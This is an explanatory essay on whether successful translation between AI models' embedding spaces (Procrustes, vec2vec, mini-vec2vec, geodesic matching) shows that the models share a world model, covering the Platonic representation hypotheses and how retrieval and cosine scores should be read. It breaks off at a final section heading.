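# Does successful translation between AI models show that they share a world model?

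## What is translated, and what a shared world model would be

A neural network converts its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers and does the rest of its work on that list. Two networks trained separately produce different lists for the same sentence, but a learned function, called a translator, can often convert one network's lists into the other's. Computer scientists first saw this with single words. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) recount in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that word vectors, the lists for single words, differed between languages by something close to a rotation, and that programs could find the rotation without seeing any translated words. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same for whole passages of text. Their translation was unpaired, meaning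 that the translator never saw both models' lists for the same passage.

Whether successful translation shows that two networks have arrived at the same picture of the world depends on what matches when translation works, and why.

### Embeddings, and why raw vectors do not compare

A model encodes each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. The set of these vectors is the model's representation space. If each list had only two numbers, an embedding could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Real models use many more, and most of the models that Jha and colleagues translated between use 768.

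What carries information is how the arrows lie relative to one another. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. For arrows of length one the sum is easy. Multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add. Here are three words in two invented models:

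| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| stream | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| piano | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

In Model A, the vectors for river and stream have a cosine of 0.8, stream and piano 0, and river and piano −0.6. The three values are the same in Model B. But comparing raw vectors across the models is misleading. River in A and river in B have a cosine of 0, and A's vector for piano is identical to B's vector for stream. Model B is Model A after a quarter turn, so the translator from A to B swaps the two numbers in each vector, then flips the sign of the new first one.

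Real models end up rotated against each other partly because training starts from random numbers. Even the same algorithm run twice on the same data gives two different sets of vectors, as Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. Many training objectives also depend only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so rotating the whole space leaves the score unchanged, and training doesn't favour one orientation over another.

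Jha and colleagues compared different models' vectors for the same text without translating them. For models built on different base networks, the average cosine between the two vectors was between −0.03 and 0.04. When they ranked 8,192 candidates by closeness, the right one came around 4,100th or 4,200th, which is what chance would give. But raw vectors can be comparable when models share a base network. Among the three models built on BERT, the untranslated cosines ranged from 0.38 to 0.68, and the right candidate almost always came first.

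*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reserves "alignment" for shared coordinates, where a readout fitted in one space works in the other without refitting. It uses "similarity" for shared neighbourhoods. Models A and B are similar in this sense but not aligned. Much of the literature uses "alignment" for both properties.

### World models and ontologies

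"World model" has two common uses. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, leave out actions and ask only whether a network represents the current state of the world.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the input is a camera image, and the candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains that model if a simple function of its internal state gives the same position as a simple description of the room itself. In symbols, g(Z) = φ(W), where W is the world, Z is the internal state it produces, g is the function that reads the state, and φ is the description. "Simple" usually means linear. The restriction matters because a sufficiently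 complicated function could extract almost anything, and the result would then be due to the function rather than the network.

Li and colleagues add three conditions that rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute it from the raw input. It is *emergent* only if the output does not already contain it, as it would if someone had trained the network to report floor-plan positions. It is *causal* only if it helps determine what the network does next. Good predictions alone are not enough, because a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and it would not be very useful to call that table a model of the game.

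In the sense that matters for translation, a world model is an internal structure whose states and changes correspond to those of the world, and which the AI model uses to predict or act. This sense combines the two uses of the term.

An ontology is the set of concepts, or internal variables, into which a model divides the world. It can vary even where predictions do not. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from two agents who agree on the probability of everything they both observe, and note that their hidden variables may still be completely different. Two navigators make the point. One records a ship's latitude and longitude, the other its distance and bearing from a lighthouse. Both know where the ship is, and a formula converts either record into the other without loss. Yet no variable in one notebook appears in the other. (Wentworth and Lorell go on to ask which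 variables would survive any such change of notebook, the idea behind "natural abstractions".)

### Five claims of rising strength

"The models share a world model" can mean several things, and people slide between them. From weakest to strongest:

1. The same items match.
2. The same distances hold.
3. The same concepts are present.
4. The concepts play the same causal roles.
5. The shared structure is true of the world.

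Each needs its own evidence, because success with one does not deliver the next.

A retrieval test measures whether items match by translating a vector and checking whether the nearest vector in the target space belongs to the same text. It can succeed even when the distances between items differ in the two models. If Model B were stretched to three times its width, a translator that included the stretch would still send "river" to "river", though the angles inside the two models would no longer match. Something like this seems to happen between image models and text models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the standard similarity measures for the agreement that large networks show by chance. After the correction, there was still agreement about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

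Matching distances would still leave open whether two models share concepts, as the navigators show. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the point with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs set off a certain internal state, and so does a horse in bad light. Does the state stand for dogs, or for both dogs and badly lit horses? Even if two networks' states match perfectly, the same puzzle applies to both. Decoding a property of the world, such as a city's location, from a model's vectors doesn't settle the matter either. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) suggests that a decoder could succeed on word associations alone, even if the model has no map, because neighbouring places turn up among similar words.

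Landau and Keren think that what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. If they are right, evidence about causal roles is also evidence about concepts, and the middle levels of the ladder are less distinct than the numbering suggests. But a model can contain information without using it much. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found a signal of whether a language model would answer correctly, and it carried over rather weakly from one model to another. Erasing the signal changed at most 5.5% of answers. Showing that states play the same role in two models requires intervening inside the models and observing what changes.

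Testing the last claim, that the shared world model is true, requires comparing it with the world itself, because two models can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### The Platonic hypotheses

Most of the current debate goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and media, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models recover more of the reality behind them as they grow and train on more varied data and tasks.

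"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses "statistical model of reality" in a fairly specific sense. It imagines a world of discrete events that each medium records without loss, and shows that certain learners would arrive at vectors whose inner products reflect how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict. This is a modest world model, because it contains facts about which events occur together but nothing about what an action would change or whether the network uses those facts.

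The evidence was also modest. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and in a text model, and counted the overlap. Better language models overlapped more, but the best score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) gave evidence that poor agreement is the more likely explanation for images and text. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, giving each model closer neighbours to choose from, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The models agreed on broad categories and little else. Overlap between models of the same medium stayed steady as the collection grew, so the result is much weaker evidence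 against translation between two text models.

A theorem by Balestriero and LeCun from October 2026 supports the original idea more firmly, under certain conditions. It concerns networks that learn by giving similar vectors to pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of one scene. In an idealised setting, networks for different media learn the same embedding up to a rotation if their training pairs link the same states of the world and the best solution is unique apart from rotation. The first condition connects the result to the world, and the geometry the networks share represents which states the training data pair together.

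Jha and colleagues proposed the *Strong* Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2025, together with their translation method, vec2vec. It holds that networks with the same training objective and medium, but different data and architectures, converge on a universal space, so a translator between them can be learned without matched examples. The word "strong" is slightly misleading. The hypothesis does make a stronger claim about what can be done with the shared structure, but it applies to fewer networks, since it drops the claim about different objectives and media. It also doesn't mention concepts or reality. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports a success for the hypothesis outside AI, in which rotations found without matched examples translated between embeddings of different people's brain scans, recorded while they looked at natural images.

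Ramidi and Scharp complain, with some justice, that the original hypothesis runs several claims together. They separate five theses:

| Thesis | Content | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Representational Alignment | Embeddings from different languages and media have a common structure | None of the others |
| Convergent Alignment | The common structure is growing | Representational Alignment |
| Alignment Accuracy | The common structure represents the world accurately | Representational Alignment |
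| Increasing Accuracy | Its accuracy is growing | Alignment Accuracy |
| Platonic Representation | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Alignment Accuracy |

How much structure models share is independent of how accurate that structure is. Models could come to share more of an error, or the structure they share could become more accurate without growing. Ramidi and Scharp accept the first thesis, reject the last and take no stand on the rest. Their best argument against the last is that two languages can share structure even for things that don't exist. Dragons don't exist, but "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in an English embedding, and its Portuguese counterpart sits near *serpente* and *monstro*.

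This counts against the claim about fundamental reality. It is a weaker objection to what Huh and colleagues formalised, since they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, and people writing about dragons is a real regularity. But their references to Plato and to science converging on truth invite the stronger reading. None of the five theses concerns causal roles, so settling them all could still leave open whether two models *use* what they share.

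### Three explanations

Suppose that translation between two models works. There are three broad accounts of why.

On the shared-ontology explanation, both models have learned the same concepts of the same world, and the translator connects each concept with its counterpart. On the shared-statistics explanation, the models learned from data with the same statistical patterns, whatever those patterns are about, and similar patterns gave similar spaces. On the shared-bias explanation, the spaces resemble each other because of the architecture, the starting weights, the training objective or the way researchers measure resemblance. The BERT family above is a small example, since its spaces were comparable before any translation. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) groups architecture, data and objectives together as constraints that shape what a system represents. Keeping data separate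 is more useful here, because an experimenter can change the data and hold the rest fixed.

These accounts are compatible, since the world may itself cause the shared statistics. Ramidi and Scharp quote Anders Søgaard, who notes that people back from a hike write "mountain", "trail" and "camping" close together because those things occurred together on the hike. On this view, the world causes the patterns in text, but it does so through human experience and interests, which also add things that don't exist, such as dragons. Doshi and colleagues built a small example by generating two artificial languages with the same abstract grammar but no surface symbols in common, and training a separate network on each. The networks' middle layers were similar, and the match with their theory suggests that those layers encode the abstract variables that generated both languages. In such a world, it is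 hard to distinguish learning the statistics well from learning the concepts.

The explanations predict different results in unusual cases. If translation depends on shared concepts, it should survive when two models learn about one world from data with quite different patterns. If statistics are enough, translation should also work between models whose data have matching patterns but no common subject. If bias is enough, some translation should be possible between models trained on unrelated data, or hardly trained at all. Large commercial models are poorly suited to such tests because their training data overlap so much, and *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes how to separate shared data from shared world structure as an open question at that scale. Ramidi and Scharp suggest using simulated worlds instead, where the experimenter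 knows the hidden factors and can control how much information about them each model receives.

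## How a translator between two models is learned

To judge whether translation works because of shared concepts, shared statistics or shared bias, it helps to know what information the learning algorithm receives. If researchers give it pairs of matching vectors, those pairs may account for some of the translator's success. Otherwise, the algorithm has to match the vectors using the shapes of the two spaces.

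### With matched examples

Paired translation starts from texts that both models have encoded. Write Model A's vectors as the rows of a matrix A and Model B's as the rows of a matrix B, in the same order, so that row 5 of each belongs to the same text. The aim is a matrix W that brings AW as close as possible to B. In the orthogonal Procrustes problem, W may rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them:

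minimise ‖AW − B‖² over all W with WᵀW = I

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. (Procrustes was the robber of Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. The name is a little unfair, since stretching is exactly what this W can't do.)

Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966 that takes only a few lines. Rotation doesn't change the lengths of A's vectors, so when we multiply out the square, only one term depends on W. That term is −2 tr(WᵀAᵀB), where tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, so the best W makes the trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition, a standard routine, factors AᵀB into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations, possibly with a reflection, and Σ only stretches along the axes. The trace can't exceed the sum of Σ's diagonal entries, and it equals that sum when W = UVᵀ.

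For river, stream and piano in the two invented models, AᵀB has the rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Its stretches are 2 and 1, and W has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the quarter turn. Multiplying A's vector for stream, (0.8, 0.6), by W gives B's vector for stream, (−0.6, 0.8). River alone is not enough to determine W, because a reflection that swaps the two numbers also sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). Another word is needed to rule out the reflection. In 768 dimensions, it takes hundreds of independent pairs to determine W completely.

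The formula always returns some W, whether or not the two spaces resemble each other, so W has to be tested on texts that were not used to fit it. Translation can fail even with matched examples. To make two image networks that were hard to translate between, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, trained them on disparate views of a picture collection in which edge outlines had replaced 85% of the images. The best direct rotation between the two worked poorly. Rotating both into a common space, fitted to these two and several ordinary networks, worked better, and translation improved as more ordinary networks were added.

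Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, traces the use of such maps for single words to Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, who fitted a linear map between languages from a small dictionary in 2013. Conneau, Lample and colleagues did this without a dictionary in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018). Words are easier to match than passages because two languages have limited vocabularies that mostly correspond. Nearly every point in one cloud therefore has a partner in the other, whereas two random samples of passages have almost no passages in common. Many of the word-translation programs also used clues such as word frequency.

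### Matching shapes without labels

If you copy a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 onto another sheet at an unknown angle, without labelling the corners, anyone with a ruler can still match them, because each corner joins a different pair of side lengths. But if the triangle is equilateral, there are six ways to match the corners. All six fit perfectly, so measuring can't show which is right.

The pairwise cosines between the vectors for the three invented words are 0.8, 0 and −0.6. Because these all differ, someone who had Model A's three vectors and Model B's three vectors in shuffled order could pair them up without knowing any of the words. If the three cosines had been equal, all six possible pairings would have fit equally well.

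Unpaired translation between real models is harder because the two samples contain different texts, so there are no corresponding points to match. Only the shapes of the two clouds of points can correspond, including where they are dense and how far apart the dense regions lie. Symmetry causes the same problem here. Let T be the correct translator, and let S be a rotation that leaves Model A's cloud looking exactly the same. Applying S and then T gives the same final cloud as applying T alone and preserves distances equally well, so an algorithm that has only the two clouds has no basis for choosing T. If the cloud is perfectly round, every rotation is such an S, and unpaired translation is hopeless even when the two models agree exactly.

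Near-symmetry is a problem too, since no two models agree exactly. If the sides of the triangle are 4.9, 5 and 5.1, and the copy is off by up to 0.2 on each side, the best-fitting match may be the wrong one. So the irregularities in the shape have to be larger than the disagreements between the models.

Learning to translate without matched examples therefore requires geometry that is both shared and asymmetric. Learning with them requires less, since matched examples would fix the rotation even for a round cloud. But neither sheet's points have to stand for the same things as the other's. The corners could be three towns on one sheet and three bolts in a machine on the other, and they would still match if the proportions agreed. Removing the matched examples rules them out as the reason translation succeeds, but it doesn't settle whether the models share concepts or statistics.

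### vec2vec, loss by loss

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec, their unpaired method, on a million vectors from each of two models. The models embedded different passages, but all the passages came from Natural Questions, a collection of users' queries with answers from Wikipedia.

Each model gets an input adapter, a small network that converts its vectors into a common middle space, and an output adapter that converts them back. Between the two adapters, vectors from every model pass through the same network, called the shared backbone. A translation from A to B goes through A's input adapter, the backbone and B's output adapter. Using A's output adapter instead of B's reconstructs the original vector. All these parts can bend and stretch a space, so the architecture doesn't force the translator to be a rotation. Four losses, which are penalties that training is designed to reduce, constrain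 the translator.

For the adversarial loss, Jha and colleagues train discriminators, networks that learn to distinguish translated vectors from ones the target model really produced, and they train the translator to make the discriminators fail. (Other discriminators do a similar job in the middle space.) The loss penalises a translator that leaves part of the target cloud empty or puts vectors where the target model never does, but it does not depend on which text lands where. If a model's vectors were spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, flipping the line end to end would leave the spread even, and so would cutting it at 0.4 and swapping the two pieces. The discriminators could not distinguish either result from the correct translation.

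The reconstruction loss penalizes any change in a vector that is mapped into the middle space and back to its own model. This keeps the adapters from throwing information away. Because the loss involves only one model at a time, it could be low even if the two models used the middle space in completely unrelated ways.

Cycle consistency requires a vector translated from model A to model B and back to A to end where it started. This rules out translators that merge two texts into one point, because nothing could separate them again on the way back. But any invertible map passes this test perfectly when paired with its inverse, so passing doesn't show that the translator preserves meaning. A translator that swapped river and piano on the way to B, then swapped them again on the way back, would have a cycle loss of zero.

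That leaves distance preservation, or "vector space preservation" in the paper. For every two vectors in a batch, this loss compares their inner product before translation with their inner product afterwards:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ − F(xᵢ)·F(xⱼ))²

Here the x's are one model's vectors, F is the translator and n is the number of vectors in the batch. A second term does the same for translation in the other direction. For vectors of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so the loss penalises any change in angle or distance. It rules out cutting the line and swapping the pieces, since neighbours on either side of the cut would end up far apart, but it allows the flip. A map that keeps every inner product among a set of vectors acts on them as a rotation or reflection, so this loss pushes a flexible network towards behaving like the W of the Procrustes problem.

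With the adversarial and distance losses combined, the task is the same as with the unlabelled triangle earlier, which is to move one cloud of points rigidly until it coincides with the other. If the cloud is symmetric, more than one motion does this, and the losses don't determine which is correct.

Jha and colleagues removed the components in turn for one pair of models with different base networks, GTE and GTR. Chance would give a mean rank of about 4,096.

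| Version | Mean cosine | Right text ranked first | Mean rank among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| No distance preservation | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |
| No cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0% | 3,941 |
| No middle-space discriminators | 0.49 | 0% | 3,897 |
| Neither distance preservation nor cycle consistency | 0.47 | 0% | 3,365 |
| No tuning of the settings | 0.50 | 0% | 4,012 |

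They conclude that every component appears to be critical. This is expected for distance preservation, given the geometry. It is more surprising for cycle consistency, because a translator that preserved every distance could not merge two texts anyway. Perhaps the cycle loss mainly helps training, in which case the effect of removing it reflects how hard the translator is to find rather than what information is needed to find it.

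Some of these zeros may also have occurred simply because adversarial training is unstable. Jha and colleagues started the full method from 15 different random settings. For two models with the same base network, 14 runs ranked the right text first at least 80% of the time, but only 3 of the 15 runs did so for models with different base networks within the fixed training budget. They count 25 fully trained models behind their results, which matches the number of translators and ablated versions they report, so each row of the table probably comes from a single run. A single failure is weak evidence when the full method fails so often. Oddly, removing both distance preservation and cycle consistency gave a better mean rank than removing either one, although it also gave the lowest mean cosine in the table.

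The method also needs a lot of data. Jha and colleagues reduced the number of GTE vectors while keeping a million GTR vectors on the target side. With 10,000 GTE vectors, the right text ranked first only 1% of the time, though its mean rank of 1,462 was still much better than chance. It ranked first 81% of the time with 50,000 vectors and 92% with 500,000, the same as with a million.

### What the algorithm still receives

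The samples in these experiments were unpaired, meaning that the algorithm never received the same passage from both models, but they came from the same collection. This helps substantially, because the shape of a cloud depends on what the texts are about. Medical records and football reports would form differently shaped clouds even inside one model, and a method that matches shapes would still try to lay one over the other. Jha and colleagues describe their assumption as knowledge of the medium and the language, for instance that the hidden documents are English text. Their training data supplied more than that, because the samples from both models had the same mixture of topics and styles.

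The translator also needed tuned settings, without which it did no better than chance. Jha and colleagues trained it from multiple starts and kept the best, but the paper doesn't specify how they chose it. They could have picked the start with the lowest training losses without using any pairs, but picking the one with the best retrieval score would have required matched examples, even if none were used in training. The result is still not trivial, because no amount of tuning could match two clouds of points that had nothing in common. But if 12 starts in 15 fail, the shared shape is much harder to find than the final scores suggest.

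### Matching clusters instead of points

That difficulty may come partly from the spaces and partly from adversarial training. Jha and colleagues had both models encode the same texts, then used standard matching algorithms to pair up the vectors. This is an easier task than vec2vec's, because every vector has an exact partner. Yet for models with different base networks, the algorithms did about as well as guessing, which seems at first to suggest that the difficulty lies in the spaces.

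Dar then got a much simpler method to work. mini-vec2vec involves no adversarial training, and its translator is a single matrix. It begins by subtracting the average vector from each cloud and scaling every vector to length one. Next it sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and calculates the cosine between every two cluster centres, which gives one 20-by-20 table per model. A search program looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables agree best, by maximising

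Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

where Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the tables and π says which cluster in B goes with each cluster in A. This is the triangle problem with 20 corners. The samples don't need to contain the same texts for it to work, as long as the same broad themes turn up in both.

Once the clusters are paired, any vector in either model can be described by its cosines with the 20 cluster centres. These descriptions are comparable across models even though the raw vectors are not. A single round of clustering is unreliable, so Dar runs 30 rounds and joins the descriptions, which gives 600 cosines per vector. For each vector in A, the program finds the 50 vectors in B with the most similar descriptions and averages them. It treats this average as the vector's missing partner, and the Procrustes formula then computes a first W from these pairs.

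This W is rough. For translation from the model GTR to the model E5, the mean cosine with the correct vector was only 0.22. But a rough translator is enough to produce better partners. The program translates a sample of A's vectors, averages the 50 nearest real vectors in B, solves the Procrustes problem again and moves W halfway towards the new solution. After 50 to 100 repetitions, the GTR-to-E5 cosine had risen to 0.48. A last adjustment with 500 clusters brought it to 0.49. (Averaging rotations doesn't give an exact rotation, so the final W is only nearly orthogonal.)

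Across all 20 directions between five text models, the right text ranked first among 8,192 candidates 96% to 100% of the time, which matches or beats vec2vec in almost every case. Dar used about 26,000 vectors on each side, and a run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results except for the pair GTE and GTR. For that pair, using 20 clusters often led to a poor solution, so Dar raised the number to 30. Even the poor solutions ranked the right text first about 90% of the time.

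So vec2vec's need for large amounts of data and its failed starts are mostly due to the method itself, since a fairly crude procedure could find the shared shape in 26,000 vectors. The standard matching algorithms probably failed because they had to pair thousands of individual points by their distances, a search that is too hard and can get stuck on many bad solutions. Pairing 20 landmarks is manageable. Dar attributes the success to landmarks that are stable across samples and few enough to match. The two models share broad themes, which give the procedure its first matches, and the details follow from those.

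### Rotating one cloud onto another

A method from August 2026 does without landmarks. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, scale all vectors to length one, so that both clouds lie on the surface of a sphere, and then turn one cloud until it fits the other. They measure the fit by

J(R) = average over all i, j of exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

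where R is the rotation and θᵢⱼ is the angle between the rotated vector i from one model and vector j from the other. A pair of vectors contributes nearly 1 if they almost coincide and nearly 0 if they are far apart. The number σ sets what counts as far. The program begins with a large σ, so that only the overall distribution matters, and lowers it step by step until only close neighbours count.

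The procedure can fail because of symmetry. A large σ blurs the clouds, and a blurred cloud has more symmetries than a sharp one. A run can therefore settle into an orientation that fits the blurred shapes but not the sharp ones, and by the time σ is small enough to reveal the mistake, the program is stuck there. To avoid this, Narayanaswamy and colleagues restart 50 times from random orientations and keep the rotation with the highest J. They found that among the high-scoring runs, a higher J (at σ of about 0.2) went with better results, so someone without any matched examples can use J to recognise a good alignment.

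They tested the method on pairs of identical image classifiers, connecting the early layers of one to the later layers of the other with the rotation they had found. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the combined network classified 96.6% of test images correctly, against 96.8% when the rotation came from 1,024 matched examples. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, the figures were 72.8% and 73.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, they were 31.2% and 34.5%. These results are impressive, but the test conditions favored the method. The two networks had the same architecture and training set, and both apparently encoded the same 1,024 images for the fit, so each point had a match, although the program wasn't given the pairings. For word vectors and for CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, the method often still needed some matched examples. Small changes in the settings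 could also have large, unexplained effects.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues hypothesize that spaces with less symmetry can be aligned better, but the symmetry of real embedding spaces has yet to be measured. They also show that a rigid fit can reveal what two models don't share. They trained one digit classifier without any zeros and aligned it with an ordinary one. The ordinary network's vectors for zeros had almost none of the other network's vectors near them. In a similar comparison of CLIP with an image model never trained on text, the pictures with the fewest counterparts included banners, pennants and scoreboards, which tend to have writing on them.

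### What a linear map implies

Both later methods use linear or very nearly linear maps, which matters more for the question of a shared world model than their speed does. A flexible network can create structure that was not there before by pulling some points together, pushing others apart and applying different rules to each region of the space. If the result then lines up with the target, part of the match is due to the translator. Li and colleagues required simple readouts in their definition of a world model for the same reason.

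A linear map has far less freedom than a flexible one. In 768 dimensions, where it sends 768 linearly independent vectors determines where it sends every other text. It also preserves addition and subtraction, so applying W to the difference between two vectors gives the difference between their translations. If moving in a certain direction in Model A makes a text more formal, a linear translator maps that direction to a single direction in Model B, whether the text is a recipe or a legal letter. A flexible translator could map it to a different direction for each. Linear readouts also carry over. If a weighted sum of B's numbers can be used to identify texts about medicine, so can a weighted sum of A's numbers, to whatever accuracy the translation has.

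Rotations are stricter still, because they keep all distances and angles. Achara and colleagues grouped short user requests by intent, using the embeddings of ten multilingual models, and scored the groups before and after rotating all ten into a common space. The score was 0.198 both times, because a rotation can't change the distances between a model's own embeddings. For retrieval, they found that linear maps which stretch some directions and shrink others did better than pure rotations. Such maps match items more closely across models by distorting each model's own distances. A high retrieval score with a rotation is therefore evidence that the models have similar distances between items, but a high score with a map that can stretch is not.

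A linear translator limits how much two ontologies can differ, without making them the same. No linear map turns latitude and longitude into distance and bearing from a lighthouse, so if the two navigators' notebooks could be translated linearly, they could not differ that much. But suppose one navigator measures position on a grid running north and east, and the other on a grid running north-east and south-east. A 45-degree rotation translates perfectly between them, yet neither of the first navigator's variables appears in the second's notebook. The rotation shows that both have the same map, but not which directions either of them treats as basic.

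The fit between real models is also much looser than in the navigators' case. After mini-vec2vec's last step, the mean cosine between a translated vector and the correct one was between 0.49 and 0.71, depending on the pair of models, or an angle of roughly 61 to 45 degrees. Dar notes that these figures look low partly because the method subtracts the average vector, which all of a model's embeddings share and which makes up 30% to 70% of their length. After the subtraction, a near-rotation puts almost every text closer to its counterpart than to any of the other 8,191 candidates, but not very close to it.

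## What the retrieval scores measure

A translator can miss its targets by a wide angle and still pick out the right text almost every time. This is possible because of how researchers compute the scores, which determines how much a translator has to get right to do well on each.

### Three scores

To test a translator from Model A to Model B, researchers encode a fresh set of texts with both models. They translate A's vector for one text and sort all of B's vectors by their cosine with the result, highest first. The rank is the position in that list of the correct vector, which is B's vector for the same text. Top-1 accuracy is the share of texts whose correct vector comes first. Mean rank is the average position, which is 1 for a perfect translator and about half the number of candidates for a random one. Mean cosine is the average cosine between each translated vector and the correct one,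 regardless of how close the other candidates are.

Translations with similar top-1 scores can miss by quite different margins. Jha and colleagues report 99% for vec2vec both from GTR to Granite and from E5 to Granite, but the mean ranks of the correct text are 1.02 and 2.20. When a translation from GTR misses, the correct text still ranks near the top, whereas for E5 it ranks around 100th on average.

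### How well vec2vec did

The table gives the range of vec2vec's results between models with different base networks. The first three rows cover 14 translation directions between text models. The last two cover five directions each and involve CLIP, which encoded only text here.

| Test | Candidates | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% | 1.0–2.9 | 0.74–0.87 |
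| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 1.0–13 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 18–1,414 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Text model to CLIP | 8,192 | 0–35% | 227–3,233 | 0.62–0.78 |
| CLIP to text model | 8,192 | 0–72% | 4–2,679 | 0.67–0.75 |

Every translator in the table was trained only on Natural Questions passages, so the results on tweets are good evidence that the map isn't specific to Wikipedia prose. The tweet scores are slightly inflated, though, because each tweet was ranked against only a tenth as many alternatives as a Wikipedia passage.

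On the medical records, the right record came first 12% of the time or less in half of the 14 directions. Jha and colleagues say that accuracy was high there too, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The results are still far better than chance, which is about 0.01%, and even the worst mean rank is in the top fifth of the list.

When vec2vec translated vectors into CLIP's, the right text ranked first 35% of the time from Granite, 31% from Stella and 0% from GTE. But vec2vec translated GTE's vectors into Stella's with 100% accuracy, so going from GTE to Stella and then to CLIP should do much better than 0%. The direct translation probably failed because vec2vec's training didn't find a map that must exist.

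### When a high cosine means little

Cosine and retrieval scores often conflict. All rows below come from Jha and colleagues. "Matching baseline" means the best of the standard matching algorithms they tried.

| Translation | Texts | Mean cosine | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to GTE | Natural Questions | 0.87 | 93% |
| GTR to GTE | Medical records | 0.84 | 12% |
| GTR to GTE, matching baseline | Natural Questions | 0.85 | 0% |
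| CLIP to Granite | Natural Questions | 0.74 | 72% |
| CLIP to GTE | Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0% |
| GTE to Qwen | Natural Questions | 0.50 | 92% |

(The test with Qwen, a much larger model, used only 1,024 candidates.)

The main reason is that many models' vectors cluster in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the cosine between unrelated sentences is usually 0.4 to 0.7 for models in the BERT family. A translator can therefore score well if it places a vector inside the cone, even at the wrong point.

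A program that ignores its input and always returns the average target vector can get a high mean cosine. Suppose all the target vectors have length one, and let m be their average. The cosine between a target vector v and m is v·m/|m|. Averaging this over all the target vectors replaces v with m, which gives m·m/|m|, or |m|, the length of the average vector. If |m| is 0.85, the program scores 0.85 without translating anything. Two texts picked at random would have an average cosine of about 0.85², or 0.72.

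The matching baseline seems to have done nearly this. For each source text, the algorithm spreads weights over the target vectors, and Jha and colleagues computed the baseline's cosine from the resulting weighted average. If the weights are spread thinly, every such average lies near m. The scores fit this explanation because they depend on the target model and hardly on the source. The baseline scored 0.85 translating into GTE from Granite, GTR or CLIP, and 0.83 translating into E5 from Granite or GTR. vec2vec also scored 0.83 from GTR to E5, so the two methods tie on cosine for that pair. However, vec2vec ranked the right text first 84% of the time, while the baseline practically never did.

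If we take 0.85 as the length of GTE's average vector, we can estimate how much of vec2vec's cosine of 0.87 comes from the part that all texts share. That part accounts for 0.72 of each vector's squared length, which leaves 0.28 for whatever distinguishes one text from another. If vec2vec reproduces the shared part, that contributes 0.72 to the cosine. The other 0.15, out of a possible 0.28, corresponds to a cosine of about 0.53 between the distinguishing parts. Dar subtracts the average before measuring, and got 0.51 for the same two models with mini-vec2vec. The two methods were probably about equally accurate here, and most of the gap between 0.87 and 0.51 comes from whether the average is subtracted.

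Cosine is still a reasonable way to sort candidates, because the shared part raises every candidate's cosine by a similar amount and so has little effect on their order. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and found cosine the best simple choice when a model's vectors vary evenly in all directions, as they do in the models people commonly use for search. When the variation was concentrated in a few directions, rank-based measures did about 20% better on average. However, the value of a cosine is misleading unless it is reported with the score a constant output would have received.

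### How little perfect retrieval demands

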